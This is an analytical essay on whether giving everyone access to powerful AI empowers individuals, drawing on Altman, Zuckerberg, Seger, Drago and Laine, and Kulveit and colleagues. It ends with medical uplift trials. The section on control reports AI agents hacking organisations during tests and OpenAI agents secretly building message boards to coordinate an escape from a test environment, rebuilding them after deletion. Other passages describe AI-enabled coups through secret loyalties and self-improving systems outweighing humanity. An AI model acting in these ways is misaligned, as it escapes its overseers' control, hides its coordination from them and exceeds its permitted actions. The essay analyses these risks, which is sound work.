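# Individual empowerment as a goal of AI deployment: the case for wide access to powerful models, and its risks

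## What does it mean for AI to empower individuals?

The goal of individual empowerment is for powerful AI to increase what each person can achieve by their own choice, and to strengthen ordinary people rather than mainly companies and governments. Its most prominent advocates run AI companies. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp. Both believe the way to achieve this goal is to give nearly everyone access to very capable models. People disagree about how much access achieves by itself and how much harm people can do with it.

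An eviction case often has a person on one side and a company on the other, and both can use the same AI model. In California, a tenant facing an eviction lawsuit must file a form called an "answer". Tenants who miss the deadline often lose by default, according to a Stanford Law School class blog about AI tools for such tenants. A chatbot can explain the form, ask the tenant what happened and draft the text in an evening. Lynn White of Long Beach, who was behind on payments for her mobile home, lost her first case with a court-appointed lawyer, then used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity on appeal. She overturned the eviction and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent, The Independent reported.

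Now suppose a law firm that works for large landlords pays for the same model and uses it to prepare ten thousand eviction filings. EasyEviction already advertises software for filing in bulk. Its advertisement, *Preparing for Growth*, promises landlords bulk uploads whether they handle "five evictions or five hundred", though this isn't evidence that language models do the filing. In August 2024, U.S. Senator Tina Smith's office announced a letter asking the Justice Department to address AI in wrongful evictions (*U.S. Senator Tina Smith Urges Justice Department*).

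Tenant and firm can both do more than before. Whether the tenant has gained depends on what one counts.

### Four parts of empowerment

Empowerment can mean access, which depends on whether a person can use the model, at what price and within what limits. It can mean ability, or what the person gets done with the model. It can also mean control over the model, including who decides how it behaves, who sees what the user types, and whether it will still be available next month. Finally, it can mean the person's power relative to institutions such as their landlord, their employer or the state, which all have AI too.

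AI can give people more access to institutions such as the courts without making them better at using them. Researchers at the University of Miami School of Law found that courts dismissed 61 percent of federal complaints filed with AI, against 54 percent of those filed without it, according to the ABA Journal. People who use a chatbot may have weaker claims to begin with, or no lawyer, so the gap doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse. But it is a reason not to assume that someone who can now file a complaint can file a good one. The journal also describes Daniel Jensen, a distributor of cannabis products who used AI in a contract dispute that reached trial. The judge found 13 inaccurate or misleading citations in his briefs.

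AI can increase a person's ability while reducing their control. Someone who lets an AI agent run their calendar, email and bank account may get far more done, but will depend far more on the company behind the agent. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complains that an unnamed leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it treated standardised testing as unethical. The model could have written the letter, but its developer's values determined whether it would. The reverse is just as common. A person who downloads a small model to a laptop gains control over it but usually gives up some ability, because the small model is weaker.

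Relative power is the hardest part to infer from the others, because it depends on what the other side gains. Suppose the model cuts the tenant's work on her answer from ten hours to one, and the firm's work on each filing from an hour to a minute. She is ten times faster but the firm is sixty times faster, so if volume decides the contest, she has lost ground despite gaining ability. But the firm's business may depend on most tenants never answering. The American Civil Liberties Union and the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel reported in 2022 that 3 percent of tenants had a lawyer in eviction proceedings, against 80 percent of landlords. If ten thousand tenants file competent answers, the firm has to argue ten thousand cases, and filing in bulk is no longer cheap. Which effect is larger probably depends on court procedure as much as on the model. Relative power can also change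 without any change in access. A court that capped bulk filings, for example, would strengthen tenants who had never used a chatbot.

### Hosted models, open weights and compute

How much control a user has over a language model depends largely on where the model runs. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training sets these numbers. Running the model means using them to predict the next fragment of a word from the text so far, then repeating the calculation for each fragment after that.

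A hosted model's file stays on the provider's computers, and users send text to the model through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software do the sending. The provider can monitor what passes through, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it and keep it. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (Seger, 2024) uses the more familiar term "open source" for a model that anyone may download, modify and build on under the developer's terms. "Open-weight" is more exact, since the developer may still keep the training data and code private.

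Intermediate arrangements exist, such as downloads for approved users only, but they can be fragile because a developer cannot recall a file once strangers have copied it. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others case by case, but a week later the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023, *Democratising AI*).

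The same difference affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, run filters that screen questions and answers, and monitor accounts and close those that look malicious. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's computers, so a hosted model can have both. An open-weight model keeps its trained refusals when downloaded, but anyone with the file can try to remove them by retraining it. Users' control over an open-weight model therefore also makes its safeguards hard to enforce.

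Running a model costs money whether a provider hosts it or users run open weights themselves. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every word fragment it produces, so a model using all of its 70 billion parameters needs around 140 billion operations per fragment. At two bytes per parameter, it also takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, several times what a good gaming graphics card holds. A provider pays for this computing power, or "compute", and recovers the money through subscriptions, usage fees or advertising. A user of open weights buys the hardware or rents it, often from another large company.

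In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman makes two claims about the cost of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying those resources by the same factor, such as ten. The second is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. These claims are rough, and Altman sells AI, but if they hold, last year's best model soon becomes cheap while this year's stays expensive. Everyone could then have access to the older model but not the newer one.

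Money for compute can buy a smarter model or more copies of the same model. Each further step in intelligence costs a multiple of the last, while ten times the money spent on copies gets ten times the work done. In the eviction case, the landlord's firm wants copies, but a tenant with one case has little use for them. So even with equal access at an equal price, the firm can use AI on a scale that she can't match and doesn't need.

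### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies spoke of democratisation before they spoke of empowerment. Microsoft wanted to take AI out of "the ivory towers", and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, adopted the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Seger and colleagues found that people used the word "democratisation" to mean four different things.

Democratising use means making AI systems easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet connections. Democratising development means helping more people to design and adapt AI, for instance by sharing models, granting computing time or teaching. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI companies earn, through taxation, philanthropy or a "windfall clause" that binds a firm to give away part of any enormous profit. Democratising governance means spreading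 influence over decisions about who may build, use and release which systems, and at what risk. Legislatures can do this, as can citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot.

The empowerment goal covers the use of AI almost completely, and its development in part, where advocates promise open models or tools that people can adapt. It mostly leaves out profits and governance, although two of the four parts of empowerment, control and relative power, depend heavily on who owns the systems and who sets their rules. Zuckerberg does address governance by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases, which limits his own power but gives Meta's users no vote.

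Seger and colleagues argue that governance should come first. They think wide use is good only so far as the people it affects want it, and that if a fair democratic process chose to restrict a model, the restriction would be the democratic outcome. They would prefer the plainer phrase "broad accessibility" when a speaker just means "make available to everyone". Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people would benefit from using it directly, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. If a designated laboratory ran the tool, the medicines could still reach everyone. Patients would then benefit without being empowered in the sense used here, because they would not direct anything.

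Zuckerberg, by contrast, writes that individuals should have the technology by default and face restrictions only "when truly required". One argument for this default is that a majority can vote to keep a useful tool from a minority for bad reasons, and a purely collective account of democratisation offers no obvious grounds for objecting. The drug-discovery case is an argument against it, because the people at risk from a toxin never chose to run the tool, and a rule based only on the user's freedom leaves them out. Much of the argument about access depends on how many capabilities resemble the drug-discovery tool and how many resemble help with a court form.

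### The goal in its advocates' words

Altman used the phrase "individual empowerment" in *Three Observations* (9 February 2025), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as a system that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields. He accepted that safety and individual empowerment would require trade-offs, but said OpenAI should lean towards empowerment because he saw the likely alternative as authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. He also worried that the balance between capital and labour could go wrong, and suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) highlighted that idea the same day. Altman's company, OpenAI, sells subscriptions, API use and advertising, so it earns more when more people use more AI.

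Fidji Simo published *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* in July 2025, when she was about to take over the OpenAI division that brings its products to the public. She listed six areas where AI could help a person: knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support (Simo, 2025). Nearly all of her examples are about what people are able to do, such as understanding a lab result or starting a business without knowing how to code.

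Nine days later, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. Unlike Altman, he argued against others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence (AI that exceeds human capacity) centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live "on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give each person an assistant for their own aims. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, and said Meta would be careful about which models it made open source. The company has a business interest in this vision because it makes such glasses and hopes billions of people will reach their assistants through Meta.

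OpenAI returned to the theme in January 2026 with *AI for self empowerment*, which focuses on what the company calls the capability overhang, the gap between what AI can do and what most people get from it. OpenAI wrote that every person, business and country needs access to its own "slice of compute". It presented its free, advertising-funded version of ChatGPT as one answer, which also brings the company users and revenue.

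In April, Altman (2026) went beyond access in *Our principles*, writing that democratic processes, not AI companies alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. This is democratisation of governance in Seger's sense. He listed empowerment as a separate principle and conceded that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of it for "resilience", society's capacity to withstand what AI brings. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that Altman presented wide access for users, rather than competition among providers, as the alternative to concentrated power. On that definition, OpenAI can describe itself as decentralising power if it widens access to its models, even while it keeps control of them.

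In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set the goal of "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and compared AI to rural electrification. Altman and Jakub Pachocki both work at OpenAI and share its interest in selling AI.

Zuckerberg's second essay for Meta, of 10 August 2026, is the fullest statement of the goal. It makes individual empowerment the first of three principles and bases its safety case on a balance of power among people who all have superintelligence. It is also more specific about user control than anything from OpenAI, promising a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, and agents that follow the user's goals rather than the company's. Zuckerberg mostly dropped his earlier caution about open source, writing that Meta would resume releasing some open models and that restricting the open ecosystem would be a mistake. He also wrote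 that most other labs build for companies, governments and other institutions, but he has a business interest in that comparison, since he plans to offer a free agent to billions of people and auction extra compute.

By the end of November the word had acquired another use. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who shares the company's commercial interest, wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still list individual agency among the things to preserve, but the main contest is now between humanity and AI, whereas in 2025 it was between citizens and authoritarian states. Keeping humanity in control of AI would not necessarily empower individuals, because a few governments and companies could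 hold that control while most people had little say. Altman added in a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people's own capabilities grow.

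## Would giving everyone powerful AI keep power in balance?

Zuckerberg thinks wide access is both the safest and the fairest way to deploy superintelligence. He made the case in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered in July, and then at length in his August essay for Meta. He argues that superintelligence becomes dangerous when a few people, companies or governments control it, or when the AI itself gains control, and that if everyone has it, they keep each other in check. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that others raise.

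### The argument and its thought experiments

His argument has roughly this form:

1. People want different and often conflicting things, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone well.
2. If one person, company, government or AI system held superintelligence alone, everyone else would be worse off.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check each other, provided that each has enough power to do so.
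4. Giving everyone superintelligence gives each of them enough power.
5. So the safest course is to give it to everyone.

The claim about conflicting wants is a reply to people who hope to perfect one benevolent AI. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. Zuckerberg thinks no technology can align one system with the goals of people who disagree, and that society should handle the disagreement as democracies do, by dividing power.

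He supports the rest with three thought experiments in the Meta essay. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he expects courts to be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses first. A business with the only superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but if everyone had it, the economy would produce more new things and spread the gains more widely.

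All three compare a monopoly with equality. They make a good case that monopoly is worse, but they leave out the situation most like the present one, where nearly everyone has some AI and a few organisations have far more. So they don't test the claim their conclusion depends on, that access gives each person enough power to check the others.

The lawyer example is probably the most persuasive. If a judge responds partly to the facts and partly to how well each side argues, then when both sides argue equally well, the outcome depends on the facts. Extra AI also stops helping at some point. A thousand more hours of legal research won't do much for a case about whether the rent arrived on time. Competition between businesses has no such limit. A retailer with more money, customers and data than its rivals can put the same model to more use, and no judge corrects the result. In security, the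 outcome depends on whether attackers find weaknesses faster than defenders repair them.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that cheap tools spread power. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives an example from the ancient world. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. Iron spread power because the ordinary soldier's weapon was good enough to beat the elite's. It is unclear whether last year's AI model on a laptop could compete with this year's model in a data centre, so the comparison suggests considering how much the best models cost as well as whether cheap ones exist.

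### Why a monopoly on AI is dangerous

The danger of concentrated power does not prove that universal access to AI is the solution. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, so it could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems did this work, the coup's leaders would not need to persuade anyone.

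They describe several ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole use of models that excel at hacking, strategy or weapons design, while nobody else had anything to match them.

Wider access helps directly against sole use. It helps much less against an army of obedient machines, because access to a chatbot doesn't give citizens military force. It might help against secret loyalties if outside experts could inspect the systems, though a customer account with the developer wouldn't be enough to inspect a military system. Even sole use could be prevented without universal access, because several rival companies, a legislature and the courts could check one another if they all had comparable systems.

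*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the same dependence on human cooperation in ordinary times. Police and soldiers come from the population, so if a government mistreats people too badly, they may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated security forces would weaken this check on governments, and AI surveillance could help a government predict protests and stop them before they grew.

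In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine reject the hope that a single well-meaning government or company could manage AI for everyone's benefit. Nobody could correct it, they argue, if it or a successor turned out to be corrupt. Zuckerberg rejects an "absolute power" for a similar reason, but he disagrees with them about what would prevent one.

### A simple contest

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the way AI strengthens each side. Suppose a person has a dispute with a firm, and the person's chance of winning equals their share of the two sides' combined strength. The person starts with a strength of 1 and the firm with 4.

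| What AI does | Person's strength | Firm's strength | Person's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Multiplies both by 10 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Adds 10 to both | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| Multiplies the person by 10 and the firm by 80 | 10 | 320 | 3% |

In every row with AI, the person is at least ten times as strong as before, but the chance of winning ranges from 3 to 44 percent.

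When AI makes each worker or each dollar more productive, it probably multiplies what both sides already have. A corner shop and a supermarket chain can both use it to write advertisements and manage stock, but the chain gains more because it has more stock, more staff and a bigger advertising budget. Long commercial lawsuits may work the same way, since each side uses AI to search documents and prepare witnesses in proportion to what it can already spend. The person's chance stays at 20 percent, and both sides now pay for AI.

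Zuckerberg's argument works best in disputes where a person lacks knowledge, because there AI comes closer to adding a fixed amount. The tenant in the eviction case may not know how to fill in her court form, and someone disputing a medical bill may not know which charges to question. A model can supply this knowledge, and more computing won't improve a form that is already correct. The firm may even gain less than the person, because it already employs someone who knows the rules. If the firm gains nothing, the person's strength is 11 and the firm's is 4, so the person wins 73 percent of the time.

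The last row resembles contests that reward volume or speed, such as high-speed share trading, flooding a public consultation with comments, and filing evictions in bulk. Extra copies of a model help a firm that files evictions in bulk, but they don't help the tenant. Meta's plan to auction extra compute would let the firm buy those copies, even if everyone paid the lowest price the auction allowed.

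In the rows where AI multiplies strength, the person's odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) change with the ratio of the person's multiplier to the firm's. A person who starts with a strength of 1 against the firm's 4 needs a multiplier four times as large as the firm's to reach an even chance. Equal access preserves the starting inequality unless AI helps the weaker side more, either because the firm has less to learn or because additional AI soon stops being useful to it.

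This is too pessimistic in one respect, because people can act together. Without AI, ten people of strength 1 have a combined 71 percent chance against the firm. If AI multiplies each person's strength by 10 and the firm's by 80, the group's chance falls to 24 percent, which is still much better than the 3 percent each would have alone. AI might make it easier for people with the same complaint to find each other and organise, but it might also make it easier for the firm to settle with them one at a time. Much of what people do with AI, such as making sense of a diagnosis, also helps them without making anyone else worse off.

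The table also omits the company that runs the model for both sides. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel supports broad distribution but argues that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself, according to an AI-assisted account by Shimabukuro (2026). Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, and that he wants as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg favours having several leading AI developers, so he could accept much of this. But these arguments imply that a balance of power needs competition among providers as well as access for users.

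### Defenders with more compute and earlier models

Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that the people who defend society must always have more power than those who threaten it. He says the police and military already have more weapons and better intelligence than citizens, and that with AI they would have more compute and sometimes more advanced models. He also wants companies to give the government "training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved before training is complete) and engineers who can help secure critical computer systems.

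But he warns that an imbalance of power between the government and individuals could lead to a totalitarian state. How can the government have more AI than citizens without creating that imbalance?

The most charitable reading is that the government should outweigh any criminal group but not the public as a whole. This is arithmetically possible, since a government a thousand times as strong as each citizen would still be weaker than a million citizens acting together. But the citizens would have to be able to act together, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make that harder.

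Zuckerberg responds that early access for the government need not delay access for anyone else, and he promises people a private mode for their agents. Both would help, but a government that receives every new model early keeps a lead even if the public's access isn't delayed. In the same essay, he calls a two-month lead between competing AI companies "incredibly valuable", so it seems odd to treat the same lead as harmless when a government has it over its citizens.

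Governments in democracies already have far more force than any citizen. Elections, courts, a free press and officials who refuse unlawful orders make this tolerable, and wide access to AI could strengthen some of these safeguards. A local newspaper could use AI to read ten thousand pages of procurement records, for instance, but it would still need a law that obliges the government to release them. In this part of Zuckerberg's argument, most of the protection comes from institutions rather than from wide access to AI.

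### One system that outweighs everyone else

The problem is harder with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg himself supposes that such a system might find ways to get a hundred or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute.

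His figure shows how small the fraction could be. If the self-improving system has 1 percent of the world's compute and uses it a hundred times as efficiently as everyone else uses the other 99 percent, it has the equivalent of 100 units against 99. With 10 percent of the compute, it has 1,000 units against 90.

Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. On these numbers, if 90 percent of the compute went to people's goals, people would direct only about 8 percent of the intelligence. They would direct a majority only if the self-improving system had less than about 1 percent of the compute, or if the labs passed its improvements on to everyone's personal agents. If the labs passed on every improvement immediately, people would direct 90 percent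 of the intelligence.

Much therefore depends on how quickly labs share what the system finds. Sharing helps them attract customers with better agents, but keeping an improvement secret gives them a lead over competitors. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, but he offers little to prevent this beyond the labs' own commitments.

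He also suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at around the same time, so that their systems check each other. Drago and Laine likewise expected several rival AI powers in The Intelligence Curse (2025), because they thought progress would be gradual and that robots and real-world data would limit it. Even so, the balance would be among a few labs and their systems. Billions of people with personal agents would have no part in it unless they controlled the labs in some other way. Zuckerberg partly concedes this when he writes that there may be no way to count on superintelligences being benevolent if people do not direct them. He proposes that labs watch such systems closely and coordinate if they see signs of harm, which relies on cooperation between companies he otherwise expects to compete.

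### When institutions no longer need people's work

Even if none of this happens and everyone has an equally capable agent, people could still lose power for an economic reason, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse". The Intelligence Curse starts from the observation that powerful organisations look after people partly because they need them. Governments tax what people earn, so they have a reason to build schools and protect property. Technology companies offer high salaries, free meals and even laundry because skilled employees can leave for a competitor. If AI does the work more cheaply, neither has the same reason to invest in people.

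A personal agent doesn't restore this leverage. A programmer can bargain with her employer because the company loses something if she leaves. If the company can use the same model to do her work, she loses most of that bargaining power, however good her own copy is. She could start a business instead, but she'd face competitors with the same model and more compute.

Oil states are the closest existing comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such countries have worse living standards and institutions than their wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand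 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear they would otherwise lose power.

Norway did better than either, which shows that the curse is not inevitable. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it now has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Votes can apparently give people leverage when their labour no longer does. Drago and Laine answer that few countries resemble Norway, and that AI, unlike oil, could replace soldiers and civil servants as well as the workers who supply tax revenue.

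Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people influence the economy and the state both deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the economy and the state need human work to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Wages pay for much of that spending, so if AI replaced workers, people would lose influence as customers as well as employees.

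They distinguish two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today, perhaps through investments or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion. Each AI system might do just what its owner asks, while competition pushes every company and government to rely less on people. If they are right, aligning each agent with its user, which is central to Zuckerberg's plan, would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

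The state could tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could shift the problem instead of solving it. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' taxes would have less need to listen to them, and citizens who depended on its payments would have to worry about displeasing it. That seems a real danger, but not a decisive argument against redistribution, since people with no income would have even less influence. The form of the payments matters, however, because a share in an investment fund that people own outright would be harder to use against them than a monthly grant that officials could stop.

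Zuckerberg disagrees that automation must outpace empowerment. He argues in the Meta essay that AI can increase what people can do faster than it takes over their jobs. He expects one-person product studios, personal biologists and other work that hardly exists yet, just as earlier generations left farming for jobs their grandparents couldn't have imagined. He adds that compute will always be limited, so it would be wasteful to use it to automate an existing job if people could use it to invent something very valuable.

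Limited compute can protect workers' wages, but how much depends on its price. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping with $5 of compute, an employer has little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $5 an hour. If inventors compete for that compute and push the cost to $50, the limit on her wage rises to $50, so invention protects her. But Zuckerberg also wants companies to build much more compute, and better software reduces how much each task requires. If the price of a given level of AI fell tenfold in a year, as Altman expects, the limit would fall from $5 to 50 cents. New jobs would have to appear in work that AI couldn't also do cheaply.

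Zuckerberg writes that recent statistics support his view, but he doesn't say which ones. Good employment figures might not settle the matter, because a few years of rising wages would also fit the account given by Kulveit and colleagues. In their simplified model, wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Distinguishing between the two accounts would require evidence on whether people keep finding tasks that AI can't do once it has become good at most of the old ones.

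*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an assumption shared by gradual scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. People who are losing their jobs but still have votes might well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't, and that businesses growing rich from AI will use their money to influence politics. That pressure probably varies in strength. For example, a country can protect the jobs of human judges without losing much trade, but it would find it harder to protect jobs in an export industry.

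Drago and Laine recommend wide access in The Intelligence Curse, comparing it with the personal computer, which gave ordinary people and small companies a technology that might otherwise have strengthened only large organisations. They want developers to concentrate on tools that make human workers more useful, so that companies need people for longer. During that time, people could acquire skills, savings and a stake in the AI economy. They expect human labour to become less competitive eventually, and they want ownership and control to be widely spread by then. They also call for stronger democratic institutions and better defences against catastrophe, partly because they think a disaster would lead governments to centralise AI.

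Zuckerberg promises people AI agents. Drago and Laine think that by the time people's work matters less, they will also need property and political power, which is closer to what Seger and colleagues meant by democratising profits and governance.

### Control of the systems themselves

All of this assumes that AI systems do what somebody wants. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has AI and neglects whether anyone can control it. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where a family rules by force when it alone has dragons, two sides that both have them fight a ruinous war, and nobody proposes making the world safer by giving everyone a dragon.

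The analogy doesn't prove much, since a writer decides what the dragons do. Newton's better evidence is that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently hacked people and organisations during supposedly routine tests. He also mentions a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause on advanced AI, raised a similar objection with Chan and Ortutay. He asked why Meta believed anyone could control something far more capable than people, when one of its own models had been among those that hacked other companies.

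Zuckerberg wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents with different goals, so that the agents compete with and check each other. If one agent tried to take money or power it wasn't entitled to, he argues, the agents of the people it harmed would resist. He sees a further check in having several leading labs whose models have different values.

How well this works depends on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5 percent chance of having a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten agents have one is about one in ten trillion. If the agents are copies of one model, they share any fault it has, and the chance is 5 percent. Billions of people could have agents with very different instructions and still depend on a few models, perhaps even one. Zuckerberg's check from rival labs therefore matters much more than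 the number of users.

Agents may also cooperate when people expect them to work separately. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking out of a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. This is evidence against assuming that agents will restrain each other just because there are many of them. It does not directly test Zuckerberg's proposal, because those agents came from one company and had no rival owners to serve. Agents that work for a buyer and a seller might behave differently.

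Zuckerberg also argues that people won't trust agents with their private affairs unless the agents serve them well. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will "by definition" have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This seems too quick, because people can judge whether an agent booked the right flight, but they can't easily judge how it would behave with far more power, or whether it gives slightly worse advice when its maker stands to gain. Wide use would reveal many ordinary faults, but it might not reveal a rare and dangerous one until that fault caused harm.

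Competition also needs time to work. Customers cheated by a company's agent can find out, sue and move to a competitor. But in Newton's examples, an engineered pandemic and a catastrophic cyberattack, the damage may be done before anyone can respond. Zuckerberg says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples of AI-assisted biology begin to appear, which is sensible if the early examples are small.

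## Does access to AI make people more capable?

Wide access can spread power only if people get more done with AI than without it. This difference is called uplift, and the best way to measure it is to give AI to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who don't get it. If people choose for themselves whether to use AI, the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from differences between the people. Most trials have looked at useful tasks such as medical decisions, exam preparation and running a shop, though one in a biology laboratory is relevant to misuse. Their results range from clear gains to losses.

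### Medical decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

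When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, with no participant involved, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

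In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations on average, so roughly a quarter of the correct answers never reached the user. People often left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of that information, and in nine of those the user never added more.

About half of the remaining correct answers were lost because people didn't use what the model told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes that a layperson would struggle to notice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the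 model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and newer ones may handle such conversations better. But more medical knowledge would have helped little with the first task, since the models could already name a relevant condition 19 times out of 20. They lacked the patient's full story and a user who could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

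A better-designed conversation can help with the first of these. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 American adults preparing for doctor's appointments. All used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. One group had an ordinary chatbot, while the others had one instructed to ask about symptoms and history, explain what the appointment would involve and draw up a list of questions. With the structured version, 73.8 percent felt prepared, compared with 57 percent with the ordinary one. Doctors who didn't know how the study worked rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2 percent of the structured conversations and 50.6 percent of the others.

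Changing how the same model ran the conversation made it more useful. But everyone in the study had AI, so the study can't show that a chatbot is better than none. All the researchers work for Google. Of the 5,960 people who enrolled, only 802 had a conversation that counted. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors', so the fact that patients felt prepared is weak evidence that they were.

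Tests that use newer models but no human participants leave many questions unanswered. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little care in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. Such scores depend partly on how testers ask the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 63.6 percent of the time in a constrained format and 70.1 percent in a more natural one. Bean and colleagues found that results from exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare.

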